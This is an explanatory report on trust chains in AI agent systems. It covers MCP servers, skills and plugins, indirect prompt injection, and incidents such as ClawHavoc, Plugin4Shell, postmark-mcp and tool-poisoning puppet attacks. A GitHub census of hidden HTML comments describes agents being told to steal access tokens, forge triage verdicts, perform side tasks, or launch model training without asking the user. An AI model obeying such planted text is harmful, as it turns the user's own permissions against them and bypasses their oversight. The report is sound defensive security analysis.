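# Trust chains in AI agent systems: analysing user, agent, tools and external data together

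## How an agent reads text and acts on it

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in several steps, calling other software as it goes. A coding agent, for example, searches a project's files, edits them and runs commands. An agent works with permissions its user has given it, but it also reads text from people the user has never met, such as web pages, emails, bug reports and replies from online services. The trust chain of such a system is the series of trust relationships that connects a user's request to its effects through the agent, tools, servers and data. Analysing the chain means asking, at each link, who could have written the text and what the next part will do with it.

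One deployment serves as the example throughout. A maintainer, who runs an open-source project on the code-hosting site GitHub, asks a coding agent to summarise the recent issues and update the documentation. Issues are posts in which users report faults or request features, and on a public project anyone with an account can normally open one. The agent can read a private repository, a store of code and files that outsiders cannot see. It can also use a shell, a text interface for giving a computer commands, and post comments on GitHub under the maintainer's account. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of fifty papers on agent security, opens with much the same request.

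### The agent loop

The language model at the centre of the agent only turns text into more text. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, calls the program around the model the harness. The harness supplies file access, command execution, permission checks and memory, and runs the loop that chains actions together. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes such a loop in detail for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The maintainer's request would pass through that loop roughly as follows.

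The harness first gathers the material for a prompt, the text that the model will receive. The maintainer's sentence comes last, after a system message, the definitions of the available tools, general instructions for the model, a description of the agent's permissions, and a note of the current folder. The prompt may also include standing instructions from the operator (whoever set up and configured the agent) and guidance that the harness collects from several sources. Each message has a role, which indicates how much weight its content should have. Bolin lists the roles, from highest to lowest weight, as system, developer, user and assistant (the model's own earlier replies).

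OpenAI's server converts the prompt into tokens, whole numbers that each stand for an entry in the model's vocabulary, often a word or part of a word. The model generates new tokens from these, and the server converts them back into text. The output is either a final answer or a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and its arguments. For the maintainer's task, the first output would probably be a tool call requesting the newest issues. The call is only a proposal until the harness carries it out. If the settings require it, the harness first asks the maintainer for permission. It then runs the call, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again.

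Bolin notes that the old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one. The model's context (everything the model receives at a given step) therefore includes the text of the issues along with the maintainer's request, and that text is still there when the model proposes to open a documentation file, rewrite a paragraph or post a comment. The cycle ends when the model produces a message for the user instead of another tool call. By then the main result is often in the files the agent has edited rather than in the message. Anthropic describes the same cycle for Claude Code.

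A model can process only a limited number of tokens at once. When a conversation grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items that represents what has happened so far, including one encrypted item. Information from an issue may therefore remain after its original wording is gone.

### The parts and the people behind them

The maintainer deals with one program, but a good many people may have written or may run the parts behind it.

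| Part | What it is | Who usually writes it | Who usually runs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | A function that the model can request by name, such as a file search | The agent's maker, or the author of a plugin or server | The harness, or a server that the harness calls |
| External API | An interface through which programs use an online service such as GitHub | The company behind the service; its users write much of the content | That company |
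| Skill | A package of instructions, sometimes with code, that an agent loads to perform a kind of task | The agent's maker, a colleague or a stranger | The agent, which loads the text and may run the code |
| Plugin | A bundle of skills, servers and other components that installs as one unit | The agent's maker, a colleague or a stranger | The harness, with the user's rights |
| MCP server | A program that offers tools and data to agents through the Model Context Protocol | A service company or an independent developer | The user, on a local machine, or a remote operator |
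| Memory | Notes that the agent keeps from one session to the next | The agent, from what it has read and done; sometimes the user | The harness, which stores and reloads them |
| Organisational data | Private code, documents, messages, customer records | Employees, and outsiders who send material in | The organisation or its cloud provider |

A tool's definition includes a plain-language description, which the harness puts in the prompt, so whoever writes the tool also writes some of the text the model works from. That is often an outside party when the tool comes from a server using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tools and data. Developers use MCP widely. In July 2026, the project counted close to half a billion downloads a month of its main development kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

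Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) specifies that the agent application, or host, keeps a separate client for each server. The host keeps the full conversation and sends each server only the information that server needs. This limits what a server can receive more than what it can contribute, because the host combines the results from all servers in the model's context.

The draft specification of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) treats tools as arbitrary code execution. Developers are to treat descriptions of a tool's behaviour as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, and hosts must obtain the user's consent before invoking any tool. The specification acknowledges that the protocol cannot enforce these principles, so protection depends on how each application implements them. Codex, for instance, runs its own shell tool in a sandbox that restricts access to files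 and the network. Bolin points out that this sandbox does not cover tools from MCP servers, which have to supply their own guardrails.

Unlike an issue, a skill is something the agent loads in order to follow it. Under the Agent Skills standard, an agent starts with only the name and description of each skill. When a task matches a description, the agent reads the full instructions into its context and follows them, running any accompanying code as needed. A plugin can bundle several skills with MCP servers and hooks, which are commands that the harness runs at set points, such as after every edit. Anthropic classes catalogues of Claude Code plugins as official, community or third-party, and one that a colleague publishes counts as third-party. Plugins from all three kinds of catalogue can run code with the user's privileges.

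A note that an agent saves to memory while reading an issue today can appear in its prompt for an unrelated task next month.

### Instructions and data in one stream

When the harness queries the model after fetching the issues, the prompt contains the operator's instructions, the maintainer's request, tool descriptions and text written by strangers. The model receives all of this as a single sequence of tokens. Special markers show where each role's text begins and ends, but they are part of the same sequence.

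Older software had a similar problem called SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a field on a web page and a vulnerable program pastes them into its own query. A parameterised query prevents this by sending the command and the user's input to the database separately, so the database never interprets the input as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C argued that language models have no comparable boundary between instructions and data. A model predicts the next token from all the text so far, and nothing in that operation inherently separates the two.

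This makes indirect prompt injection possible, in which an attacker places instructions in content that an agent reads while working for someone else. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) is an early description of the problem. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker was the user, typing directly into the system. Greshake and colleagues observed that once an application retrieves documents, an attacker with no access to the application can plant text where it is likely to find it, in a web page, an email or a code repository. They demonstrated attacks on Bing's GPT-4-powered chat, code-completion engines and their own test applications, and compared processing untrusted retrieved text to running arbitrary code. In the maintainer's case, the attacker would need a GitHub account and an issue that the agent fetches.

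A planted instruction often fails. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) gave agents a shell and a file of secrets and asked them to summarise a web page. The page contained a fake user command to send the file out. In a run of 100 attacks, between 0 and 2 per cent succeeded, except against one small open model, where 26 per cent did. When the planted text also imitated the style of the model's own reasoning, the success rate rose to between 56 and 70 per cent.

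To find out why, Ye and colleagues trained classifiers to identify, from a model's internal activations, which role it assigns to a piece of text. The training passages were identical apart from their role markers, so the classifiers could learn only the effect of the markers. The researchers then marked all of a short conversation about gardening as user text. The passages in the style of model reasoning still registered as reasoning, with an average probability of 85 per cent, against 2 per cent for user text, so their style had overridden the marker. In a further test, on harmful requests in a chat setting, the researchers reworded the imitation reasoning to remove its style but keep its argument, and the attack's success rate fell from 61 to 10 per cent. This is fairly strong evidence that style causes the confusion. The models in the attack tests all date from 2025, so the rates are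 a poor guide to newer models. The mechanism is likely to last longer, at least while models receive every role's text in one stream.

Whether a different design could remove the weakness is an open question. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that perfect prevention is impossible in models that map instructions and data into the same representation without enforcing a separation between them. The proof does not rule out making attacks rarer, and it does not cover architectures that enforce a separation. *Multi-Stream LLMs* (2026) tests a model that takes system text, user text and other inputs in parallel streams, which is a step towards such a separation. Without special security training, this model resisted injection better than one trained on the same data in a single stream, though both did poorly in a test that lets the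 attacker keep trying to extract a hidden secret. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists separating instructions from data as a key research problem, qualified by "if attainable". *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) rates the delimiters and role labels now in use as useful engineering practice that creates no hard security boundary.

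### Trust, authority and boundaries

If some hostile text gets through, its consequences depend on what the agent can do. Authority is what a part of the system is technically able to read or do through its permissions and access tokens (digital keys, unrelated to the tokens of text above). The maintainer's agent has authority over a private repository, although summarising public issues does not require it. An outsider who steers the agent can use that authority, which makes the agent what security engineers call a confused deputy.

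Trusting a part of the system means relying on it, so that harm can follow if it misbehaves. A part is trustworthy if it deserves that reliance, and a trusted part may not deserve it. A maintainer who installs a plugin without looking inside trusts the plugin, whether its author is careful, careless or malicious. Similarly, the user or operator decides which servers count as a "trusted server" under the MCP rule about descriptions, and that decision doesn't change the server. An issue may be honest and accurate and still be untrusted content, which is text or data that someone other than the user or the system's operator could have written or changed. Because the label depends on who could have written or changed the content, the agent can apply it before anyone knows whether the content is hostile.

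A trust boundary is a point where data or control passes between parts that are not trusted to the same degree. Chen and colleagues identify seven in agent systems, and the maintainer's request may cross all of them:

- between the user and the agent, where an ambiguous request can already lead to harm;
- between outside content and the agent, where the issues come in;
- between planning and execution, where a proposed command becomes a real one;
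- between the agent and a tool, whose behaviour may go beyond its description;
- between the running tool and the host computer, with its files and credentials;
- between memory and future sessions;
- between the organisation and the supply chain that delivers its skills, plugins and servers.

A threat model describes who might attack a system, by what route, and what they could damage or steal. For an agent, a model-only threat model covers only whether the language model follows malicious input. A whole-path threat model covers every entry point, part, authority and outward action together. An entry point is a place where untrusted content can get into the system, and an outward action is one with an effect outside the agent's context, such as posting, sending, pushing code or running a command. For the maintainer's agent, the model-only version would test how the model responds to hostile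 issues. The whole-path version would include that test and also record who can open an issue, which repositories the access token covers, what the shell can reach and who can read the comments the agent posts.

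## What a trust chain is, tested on plugins, skills and servers

Suppose the maintainer installs a documentation plugin from a public marketplace. Saying that the maintainer trusts the marketplace does not specify what the maintainer trusts it to do. Its staff may have read the plugin's code, confirmed who wrote it, or done neither. The full form of a link in a trust chain is therefore "A relies on B for property P under conditions C". Here the maintainer (A) might rely on the marketplace (B) to have reviewed the plugin's code competently (P), provided that the code has not changed since the review (C).

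### Why links do not add up

Reliance is not transitive. If A relies on B, and B relies on a third party, D, it doesn't follow that A has grounds to rely on D. For example, the maintainer may rely on the marketplace for safe code, while the marketplace relies on the plugin's author for an accurate listing. Neither link is evidence that the author writes safe code.

The step from A to D needs extra assumptions. B must rely on D for the same property that A needs. A must also rely on B to pick others who have that property, and a careful programmer can be a poor judge of other programmers. Finally, the conditions on both links must hold when A acts.

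Web browsers use a chain designed to meet these requirements. A browser comes with a list of certificate authorities, organisations that confirm which cryptographic key belongs to which domain name. An authority on the list can sign a certificate for a second authority, which then signs a website's certificate. Every certificate ties a key to a name, and by signing, the first authority expressly permits the second to issue certificates. The conditions are explicit too, because certificates expire and an authority can revoke them early. The chain establishes only that a key belongs to a domain name, so a fraudulent shop can hold a valid certificate for its own domain.

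Software supply chains look similar but usually lack these features. A package depends on other packages, which depend on others in turn, and a developer who reads the first package learns little about the code it will download later. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) examined 6,309 skills from two marketplaces, of which 2,871 declared a dependency. About 99 per cent of those left at least one dependency without a fixed version, so the dependency's code can change while every file in the skill stays the same.

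A single installation may also create several links. GitHub's *Agent Plugins 1.0 in VS Code, Copilot CLI, and the Copilot app* (2026) presents an open standard for plugins that work in all compatible agents. A maintainer who approves a plugin relies on whoever wrote its skills, whoever wrote its MCP servers and whoever runs the services behind them.

For plugins, skills and servers, it helps to separate four properties that people often run together when they call a component trusted.

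| Property | What it means for the maintainer's plugin | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Authorship | The named author really published it | Whether that author is honest and careful |
| Delivery | The files on the maintainer's computer are the files that someone reviewed | Whether the review missed anything |
| Behaviour | The code does what its description says and nothing else | What outsiders have written in the data it fetches |
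| Content | The text it returns is accurate and carries no hostile instructions | What the agent is able to do with that text |

### Authorship: the ClawHavoc campaign

OpenClaw is an agent that people connect to their email, calendars and chat accounts, and ClawHub is the community marketplace for its skills. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), publishers on ClawHub in early 2026 needed only one instruction file and an account more than a week old, and no skill marketplace required publishers to verify their identity.

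When the security company Koi (2026) audited all 2,857 skills on ClawHub, it found 341 malicious ones. It attributed 335 of them to one campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. The skills posed as cryptocurrency tools, video summarisers and automatic updaters, and 29 had names similar to that of ClawHub's command-line tool. The attackers inflated download counts and ratings so that their skills ranked above legitimate ones.

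The malware was outside the skill. Each skill's documentation looked professional and listed another program that the user had to install first. On Windows, this was a password-protected archive, which keeps automatic scanners from looking inside. On a Mac, the user had to copy a script from a web page and paste it into the terminal. The script downloaded a program that steals passwords, browser data, cryptocurrency wallets and the keys developers use to log in to other machines. A reviewer who checked only the code in the package could have missed the attack, because the dangerous step was an installation instruction in the documentation.

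Six other skills worked differently. Two had a backdoor in the middle of working search code for a prediction market, so using the skill normally gave the attacker control of the computer. Another posed as a weather tool and sent the agent's configuration file, including its credentials, to an outside address.

Counts of the campaign's skills differ with the date and the method. Koi's total had risen to 824 by 16 February, when the marketplace held more than 10,700 skills. Antiy's *ClawHavoc* (2026) counted at least 1,184, and *Towards Secure Agent Skills* reports that the company traced them to twelve publisher accounts, one of which had published 677. Verified identities would have made it harder for those publishers to return under new names, but would not have exposed them in advance, because a new publisher with a genuine name has no record, good or bad. According to The Hacker News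 (2026), ClawHub has since added a way to report skills, which helps only after somebody has noticed a problem.

### Delivery: Plugin4Shell

A review is useful only if users receive the code that the reviewer read. Marketplaces try to ensure this by pinning, which means recording a plugin's commit hash, a 40-character string that identifies one snapshot of the code in git, a version-control system. The agent then installs that snapshot, even if the author later publishes a new version.

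In September 2026, *Plugin4Shell*, by the security company AIR, described a flaw in how four coding agents (Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI) handled pins. Each agent requested the pinned commit but never checked which code it received.

*Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) explains how an attacker could exploit the gap. Git allows a branch, a named line of development, to have a name that looks exactly like a commit hash. If a branch and a commit share a name, git checks out the branch. Whoever controls a plugin's repository can therefore name a branch after the pinned hash and put different code in it. The agent installs that code without the victim having to click on anything, and reports a clean installation at the pinned commit. Gemini CLI had a variant of the fault, in which it fetched the right commit but a later step could replace it with another branch.

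The chain failed because no link ensured that the installed files were the reviewed ones. The maintainer relied on the marketplace to review one snapshot, and it did. The agent relied on git to turn a name into code, and git did so by its own rules. To fix this, the agent needs about one line of code that checks which commit it has after the checkout and stops if that commit differs from the pin.

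That repair has to be made in the agent. A marketplace could accept only plugins from code hosts that forbid branch names that look like hashes, but AIR notes that this would exclude hosts the agents officially support and would not help with Gemini CLI. As of 21 September, Anthropic and OpenAI had released fixes, Microsoft had not, and Google did not plan to, because it was retiring Gemini CLI.

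AIR sells protection against such attacks, and its claim that millions of agents are affected is hard to check. The flaw itself is well supported, since two of the vendors changed their products in response. An attacker needs control of the plugin's repository, but that may be easier to get than it sounds. AIR had earlier reported the takeover of the repositories behind 925 skills already in use, which reached 134,000 agents by AIR's count.

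### Behaviour: the postmark-mcp package

Postmark is a service that sends email for other companies' software. A developer published postmark-mcp, an MCP server that let agents send email through Postmark, on the public code registry npm. Koi, which discovered the problem, reports that fifteen versions worked as described. Version 1.0.16 then added a single line that blind-copied every outgoing message to an address the developer controlled. The emails such a tool handles include password resets, invoices and internal memos.

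ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates that version's release to 17 September 2025. A public warning, OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), followed on 26 September. The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi made contact, but this did not affect copies already installed.

Authorship was also a problem. Koi found that the developer had taken the code from Postmark's repository and published it on npm under the same name. Postmark says it had nothing to do with the package and had not published its MCP server on npm. Koi describes the developer as an engineer who used a real name and had a profile full of legitimate projects. The package would therefore have passed a check that its publisher was a real person with a good record, but not a check that its publisher was Postmark.

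Users had reason to rely on the fifteen good versions. The next version contained different code under the same name, and anyone whose software updated automatically received it without making a new decision.

The language model made no mistake in this case. It called a tool to send an email, and the email was sent, but the server's code added the extra recipient where the model couldn't see it. No hostile text reached the model, so a threat model covering only the language model would have missed the attack.

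It is unclear how many people lost data. Koi cited 1,500 downloads a week and guessed that about 300 organisations were affected. ThaiCERT puts total downloads before the package's removal at just over 1,643, which makes Koi's guess look high.

### Content: honest servers and poisoned descriptions

Now suppose that the maintainer's agent fetches issues through an unaltered copy of GitHub's genuine MCP server, which works as documented. When the agent requests an issue, the server returns the text a stranger typed, including any instructions in it. This is correct behaviour, since a server that rewrote issues would be faulty. The server's sound authorship, delivery and behaviour are no reason to rely on that text.

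The same is true of skills. *Scan Before You Install* (2026) points out that a skill written in good faith can have weaknesses that lead an agent to run commands from untrusted content or disclose files. An attacker who controls something the agent reads may even get it to chain operations from two skills and send data out, without changing either skill.

A server also contributes its own text. In tool poisoning, an attacker writes instructions into a tool's description. Because the harness places tool descriptions in the prompt, a poisoned one can influence the agent before it calls that tool, and can change how it uses other servers' tools. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) calls this second effect a puppet attack. One server in the paper's tests only gives the time in different time zones, but its description contains instructions to reroute cryptocurrency payments that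 the agent makes using another server.

A user who reads every description before approving a server is still exposed to what Bühler and colleagues call a rug pull, in which a harmless description changes after the server has gained the user's trust. In their example, a weather tool's description changes after the third call to tell the agent to read a configuration file and retrieve the keys in it. The user approved only the old description. The protocol's exception for trusted servers increases the risk, because the user has already accepted this server.

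### How many skills are unsafe, and in what sense

The most-quoted figure on agent skills is that 26.1 per cent contain a vulnerability. It comes from *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which collected 42,447 skills from two marketplaces in December 2025. The percentage applies to the 31,132 that remained after the study removed duplicates, very short skills, non-English skills and skills whose repositories had disappeared.

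The researchers first used a scanner to search instructions and scripts for suspicious patterns, such as code that reads passwords or sends data to a fixed address, and a second set of tools to look for hidden text and manipulative wording. A language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then read in full each of the 12,847 skills flagged by either method and confirmed the findings in 8,126. The researchers compared the results with 200 skills that two experts had labelled by hand. The system was right about roughly 87 per cent of the skills it flagged, and it found about 83 per cent of those it should have. Allowing for such errors, the researchers put the true share between 23 and 30 per cent.

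In this study, "vulnerability" covers deliberate malware, careless code that an attacker could exploit, and patterns that are merely risky, because the method could not reliably tell them apart. Nearly half of the flagged skills, 12.8 per cent of the total, had only low-severity problems, such as a dependency without a fixed version or more permissions than the task needs. Another 8.1 per cent had medium-severity patterns that might be innocent. The remaining 5.2 per cent had patterns that the researchers considered strong signs of malice or immediate danger. Even this last figure should not be read as a malware rate, because when the researchers read the 87 riskiest skills themselves, they found clear signs of malicious intent in only 23.

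Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, counted only malicious skills. They gathered 98,380 skills in January 2026 and used pattern matching to select 4,287 suspicious ones. They ran each one in an isolated container stocked with fake credentials and recorded what it did. Of these, 762 did something suspicious, and two researchers reviewed each of them and confirmed 157 as malicious. That is 0.16 per cent of the collection, and a single actor was responsible for more than half of the 157. The figure is a minimum, because the team never ran the skills that matched no pattern, and malicious code can stay inactive for longer than a short test lasts.

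Later counts vary just as widely. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) scanned 134,934 skills and identified 82 that hid a malicious payload behind legitimate-looking functions, though people reviewed only a sample of the flagged skills. Pandey and colleagues ran the newest of the large audits, scanning their 6,309 skills in July and August 2026. Models classified 5.4 per cent of them as malicious or suspicious.

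| Audit | Skills examined | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Wang and colleagues | 31,132, December 2025 | Malicious, careless or risky patterns | 26.1% |
| Liu, Chen and colleagues | 98,380, January 2026 | Malicious behaviour, seen in a test run and confirmed by hand | 0.16% |
| Koi | 2,857 on ClawHub, early 2026 | Malicious skills, nearly all from one campaign | 11.9% |
| *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* | 134,934, published June 2026 | Concealed malicious payloads, confirmed in a sample | At least 0.06% |
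| Pandey and colleagues | 6,309, July and August 2026 | Model's score for malicious intent | 5.4% |

Pandey and colleagues note that their 5.4 per cent is close to the 5.2 per cent in the December audit and treat the match as weak evidence for both. The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because about a third of the skills with any threat signal in their sample were offensive security tools, which a legitimate tester might want, and they have not yet measured how many of their threat verdicts are correct. They did read 140 of the skills with benign verdicts in full and found no missed threat. All these counts most likely mean that deliberate malware is rare on most marketplaces, with bursts where publishing is easy, while careless construction is common everywhere.

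Bad actors also come back. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) reports 76 malicious skills confirmed by hand, and describes copies of the same skill under new names and authors.

For a user, the more important result in *Beyond Maliciousness* may be how much a harmless skill can reach. The researchers searched each package for evidence of what the skill could do with the agent's existing access. Half could run shell commands, 31 per cent could send data over the network and 13 per cent could get at credentials. Among the skills with the highest exposure scores, four in five had a benign verdict. A marketplace that checks only whether a skill is hostile would let all of these through without a warning, although each one gives an attacker more capabilities to exploit if hostile text reaches the agent later.

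Screening by marketplaces has had limited success. *MalSkills* (2026) confirmed 400 malicious skills across seven registries, including 262 on three registries that advertise security checks. Users also have difficulty comparing scanners. *Skill or Threat?* (2026) collected the public audit reports for 1,082 candidate skills listed on two marketplaces, and only 386 had traceable reports from all four scanners in the study. Users can't rely on popularity instead, because Pandey and colleagues found no trend in threats across popularity levels on one marketplace, and on ClawHub they found a difference only between the least and most downloaded groups.

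Less is known about MCP servers. Liu, Wang and colleagues cite an early study in which 7.2 per cent of servers were vulnerable and 5.5 per cent showed tool poisoning. Bühler and colleagues used language models to work out what access 296 of the most popular servers need. About 83 per cent use the network, 74 per cent read files and 80 per cent read environment variables, where programs often keep passwords and keys. Such software ordinarily needs this access, but a server with all three kinds has enough to steal a secret.

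### Pinning and signing

Pinning controls which version of a component is delivered. A working pin on version 1.0.15 of postmark-mcp would have kept the hidden recipient out, but Plugin4Shell shows that pinning works only if the agent checks what was delivered. A pin also preserves whatever was wrong with the code when it was reviewed, and it delays security fixes until somebody reviews the new version. It does not cover anything the component fetches for itself. The malware in the ClawHavoc skills was a separate download, so a pinned skill would still have led to it. If a server runs on someone else's computer, the user has no copy of the code to compare with a pin. The agent application could still store the tool descriptions that the user approved and ask again if one changes, which would expose a rug pull of the kind Bühler and colleagues describe.

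A digital signature helps verify authorship, and also delivery if the agent checks the signature against the files it received. The author signs a release with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed those exact files. If Postmark had signed its releases and users had known to expect its key, the imitation would have stood out. Signatures would also have stopped a Plugin4Shell attacker who had taken over a repository without obtaining the author's key. But a valid signature doesn't show that the author's intentions are good. The developer of postmark-mcp could have validly signed version 1.0.16 as well as the fifteen versions before it.

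### Declared permissions

A third approach asks a component's author to state in advance what it needs, as with phone app permissions. The Agent Skills format has a similar field where a skill's author can list tools, but its effect is nearly the opposite of a phone permission's. Listing a tool approves it in advance, and in at least one major agent this removes the confirmation prompt for that tool while leaving every other tool available. Nothing checks the list against the contents of the package.

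Of the 6,061 skills whose header Pandey and colleagues could read, only 770 declared any capabilities, and 59 per cent of those understated what the skill could do. On ClawHub the figure was 88 per cent. Earlier research on phone apps and browser extensions found the opposite: developers requested more permissions than they needed. The researchers attribute the difference to enforcement. A phone app cannot use a permission it never requested, so its developer has a reason to request plenty, whereas a skill works the same whether or not its developer declares a capability.

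### Confinement at run time

AgentBound, a system built by Bühler and colleagues, adds the access enforcement that MCP servers lack. Each server has a manifest listing the kinds of access it may have, such as reading files or contacting the network. The server runs in a sandbox that blocks everything else, and the user grants access to particular folders, addresses or variables as needed. The server's code doesn't have to change.

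Writing manifests by hand for thousands of servers would be slow, so the researchers had language models derive them from source code. They sent 96 of these manifests to the servers' developers for review. About three-quarters of the developers did not respond, so the reported accuracy of 80.9 per cent rests on very few answers. The paper's percentages imply that 17 developers accepted the manifest and 4 rejected it. A second test, in which two of the researchers wrote manifests for 48 servers themselves, gives firmer support. The automatic versions matched theirs on 96.5 per cent of the individual permissions. In most of the mismatches, the models had left out a permission, which would cause a server to fail at some task rather than give it too much access.

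To test the protection, the team first wrote a server that steals a private login key. The server succeeded without a sandbox. When the sandbox blocked the network, the server could read the key but not send it anywhere, and when the sandbox also restricted file access, the server could not read the key. The team then tried 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections. The sandbox stopped the nine attacks that tried to use files, commands or network addresses outside the manifest. These included the rug pull and two servers that secretly switched to an attacker's address. The sandbox added only a few hundred milliseconds to a server's startup and less than a millisecond to each operation after that.

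The sandbox did not stop attacks that stayed within the permitted resources. The time server with the poisoned description succeeded because the server did nothing unusual, and the agent made the diverted payment through another server that had permission to make payments. A database attack similarly succeeded because the server needed the database for its normal work. Bühler and colleagues acknowledge this limit, which is common to all access control.

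The sandbox would probably not have stopped postmark-mcp either. A server that sends email through Postmark must be able to contact Postmark, and the hidden recipient was one more field in an otherwise legitimate message. To catch it, a check outside the server's code would have to compare the recipients of each outgoing email with those the user approved.

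## Where untrusted content enters: issues, README files and tool responses

Even if a maintainer has pinned every plugin and sandboxed every server, their agent still reads issues written by strangers. It helps to sort the places where such text can enter by who can write it and whose agent reads it.

Who is at risk from untrusted content depends on who writes it and whose agents read it. Strangers can write issues, and the agents that read them are mainly the maintainers' own, working with the maintainers' permissions, so a hostile issue threatens the project. The maintainers write the README, which introduces the project and usually gives installation steps. It mainly reaches the agents of visitors, such as a developer who asks a coding agent to install the project, so a hostile README threatens people who want to use the project. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo,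 2026) draws this contrast for GitHub. The same analysis works for other entry points.

| Entry point | Who can write the text | Whose agent usually reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Issue or comment | Anyone with a GitHub account, on most public projects | The maintainers' |
| Pull request (a proposed change to the project's files) | Anyone who offers a change | The maintainers' |
| README file | The maintainers, and contributors whose changes they accept | Visitors' |
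| Web page | The site's owner, its hosting company, and anyone who can post there | Any visitor's |
| Tool response | Whoever runs the server, and whoever wrote the data it returns | The agent of the user who called the tool |
| Email | Anyone who knows the address | The recipient's |
| Group chat | Every member of the group | The agent of any member who has connected one |

Text can move from one row to another. A stranger's change to a README begins as a pull request, which the maintainers' review agent reads. If the maintainers accept the change, visitors' agents read the same text in the README.

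Even an honest server passes on text that strangers wrote, so the first question has to cover the data in a tool response as well as the server that sent it.

Google Cloud groups the files in a repository differently, by whether they execute, instruct, connect or extend. This grouping helps work out what a file can do, but it puts a colleague's setup script in the same group as a stranger's.

### What people hide on GitHub

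Researchers had shown many times in tests that planted text can hijack coding agents. Nakibly and Babo, of the security company Radware, wanted to know how often people try this on GitHub itself. Their census covered about 145 million items. They collected every public issue and pull request opened between June and September 2026, about 95 million in total. About 48 million more items, including comments, came from GH Archive, a public record of GitHub activity, and dated back as far as August 2025. The rest were the README files of the two million repositories with the most stars, which users give to bookmark a repository.

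The researchers first searched a month of posts for typical attack phrases. This produced 123 candidates, but 116 were false alarms, mostly ordinary English that happened to match or people discussing prompt injection. They then looked instead for text that people cannot see on GitHub's page but most agents receive. Nearly all of it was in HTML comments, which are in the raw text but which GitHub never displays. When an issue contains such a comment, the maintainer's agent reads text that the maintainer does not see on the page.

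| Step, for issues, pull requests and comments | Items left |
|---|---|
| Start of the scan | 142,716,078 |
| A program kept items with hidden text, ignoring routine markers from bots | 4,902,477 |
| A fast language model kept possible instructions to an AI agent | 34,448 |
| A stronger model checked those | 13,141 |
| A comparison removed text copied from the projects' own templates | 5,251 |
| People reviewed every remaining item | 2,281 |

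The last step removed 1,901 false alarms and owners' tests of their own agents, 1,028 markers that no AI appeared to read, and 41 items that were declared security tests or attacks on ordinary automation. The models had labelled 1,019 of the 5,251 items as attacks. The reviewers agreed with only 32 of those labels and found 11 attacks that the models had put in another category. A count based on the models' labels would have been more than twenty times the reviewers' count, which is a reason for caution about the skill audits that rely on a model's verdict.

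The 2,281 findings come from 435 repositories, or about 16 per million items. Most are harmless. In 1,519 of them, projects use hidden notes to coordinate their own agents. Another 374 steer what an agent writes, for example by asking an AI reviewer to comment in Japanese, and 345 are defensive, such as a request that agents leave the human part of a form alone. Only 43 are attacks, which the researchers define as text that tries to make another party's agent act against that party's interests, regardless of who wrote it.

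That is about one attack in 3.3 million items. Thirty-nine of the 43 attacks were in issues and four in pull requests. The attackers did not pick their targets at random. Seventeen attacks addressed a triage agent, which sorts and labels new issues, five addressed an agent that runs in a project's automated build and test system, and two addressed a code reviewer. The other 19 were for any agent that happened to read them. Nineteen of the 43 attacks targeted repositories belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic. Nine named the agent's real tools or output fields, which appear only in the project's workflow files, so the attacker had read those files first.

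One in 3.3 million is therefore a poor estimate of the risk for a well-known project that runs a triage agent in public. Gemini CLI's repository alone received four attacks between March and August 2026.

The most common goal, in 19 attacks, was to steal secrets. One issue on the Gemini CLI repository looked like an ordinary bug report about a crash, but it contained a hidden comment addressed to the project's duplicate-finding agent. The comment named the shell tool that the agent really has and asked it to store the workflow's access token in disguised form under a harmless-looking name, where a later step might print it. In eight attacks, the goal was to forge an agent's verdict. One, on a Microsoft project, was written as an internal note saying that the issue had already passed review, so that the triage agent would let it through.

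The remaining 16 were attempts to use the agent for a side task, and 11 of them came from one account. It filed the same issue in 11 of its own repositories, requiring any agent that took up the work to star all of the account's repositories, follow the account and copy the repository before fixing anything. Here the repository owner was the attacker and whoever sent an agent to help was the victim, which reverses the usual roles for an issue. The table's entries are therefore only defaults, and the second question has to be answered for each case.

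Hidden text directed at agents turned up in the READMEs of 107 repositories. In 80 it steered what agents write, in 23 it was defensive, and in four it was an attack. The four attacks used only two different texts, each found in one repository and a renamed copy of it. One was an encoded instruction to buy a particular digital token. The other was an instruction for any coding agent to download, launch and train a large model without asking its user for confirmation. A further scan of 250,000 READMEs from repositories created in one week of October 2026 found no attacks. This fits the small number of attacks among the 107, since an attack in a README normally needs a maintainer who is willing to harm the project's own users.

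Attacks stay online for a long time. On 10 November 2026, 34 of the 43 were still up with their hidden text intact, some of them in issues that the maintainers had closed. An agent that searches old issues for background can still fetch these attacks. Only one of the attacked projects had removed the post.

Some of the 43 may be security research. The author accounts that still existed had a median age of 2.8 years, and six of the 43 sent data to services that researchers use to prove that an attack has run. Nakibly and Babo count these as attacks because such services can receive real secrets, and because a project cannot tell a successful probe from a theft.

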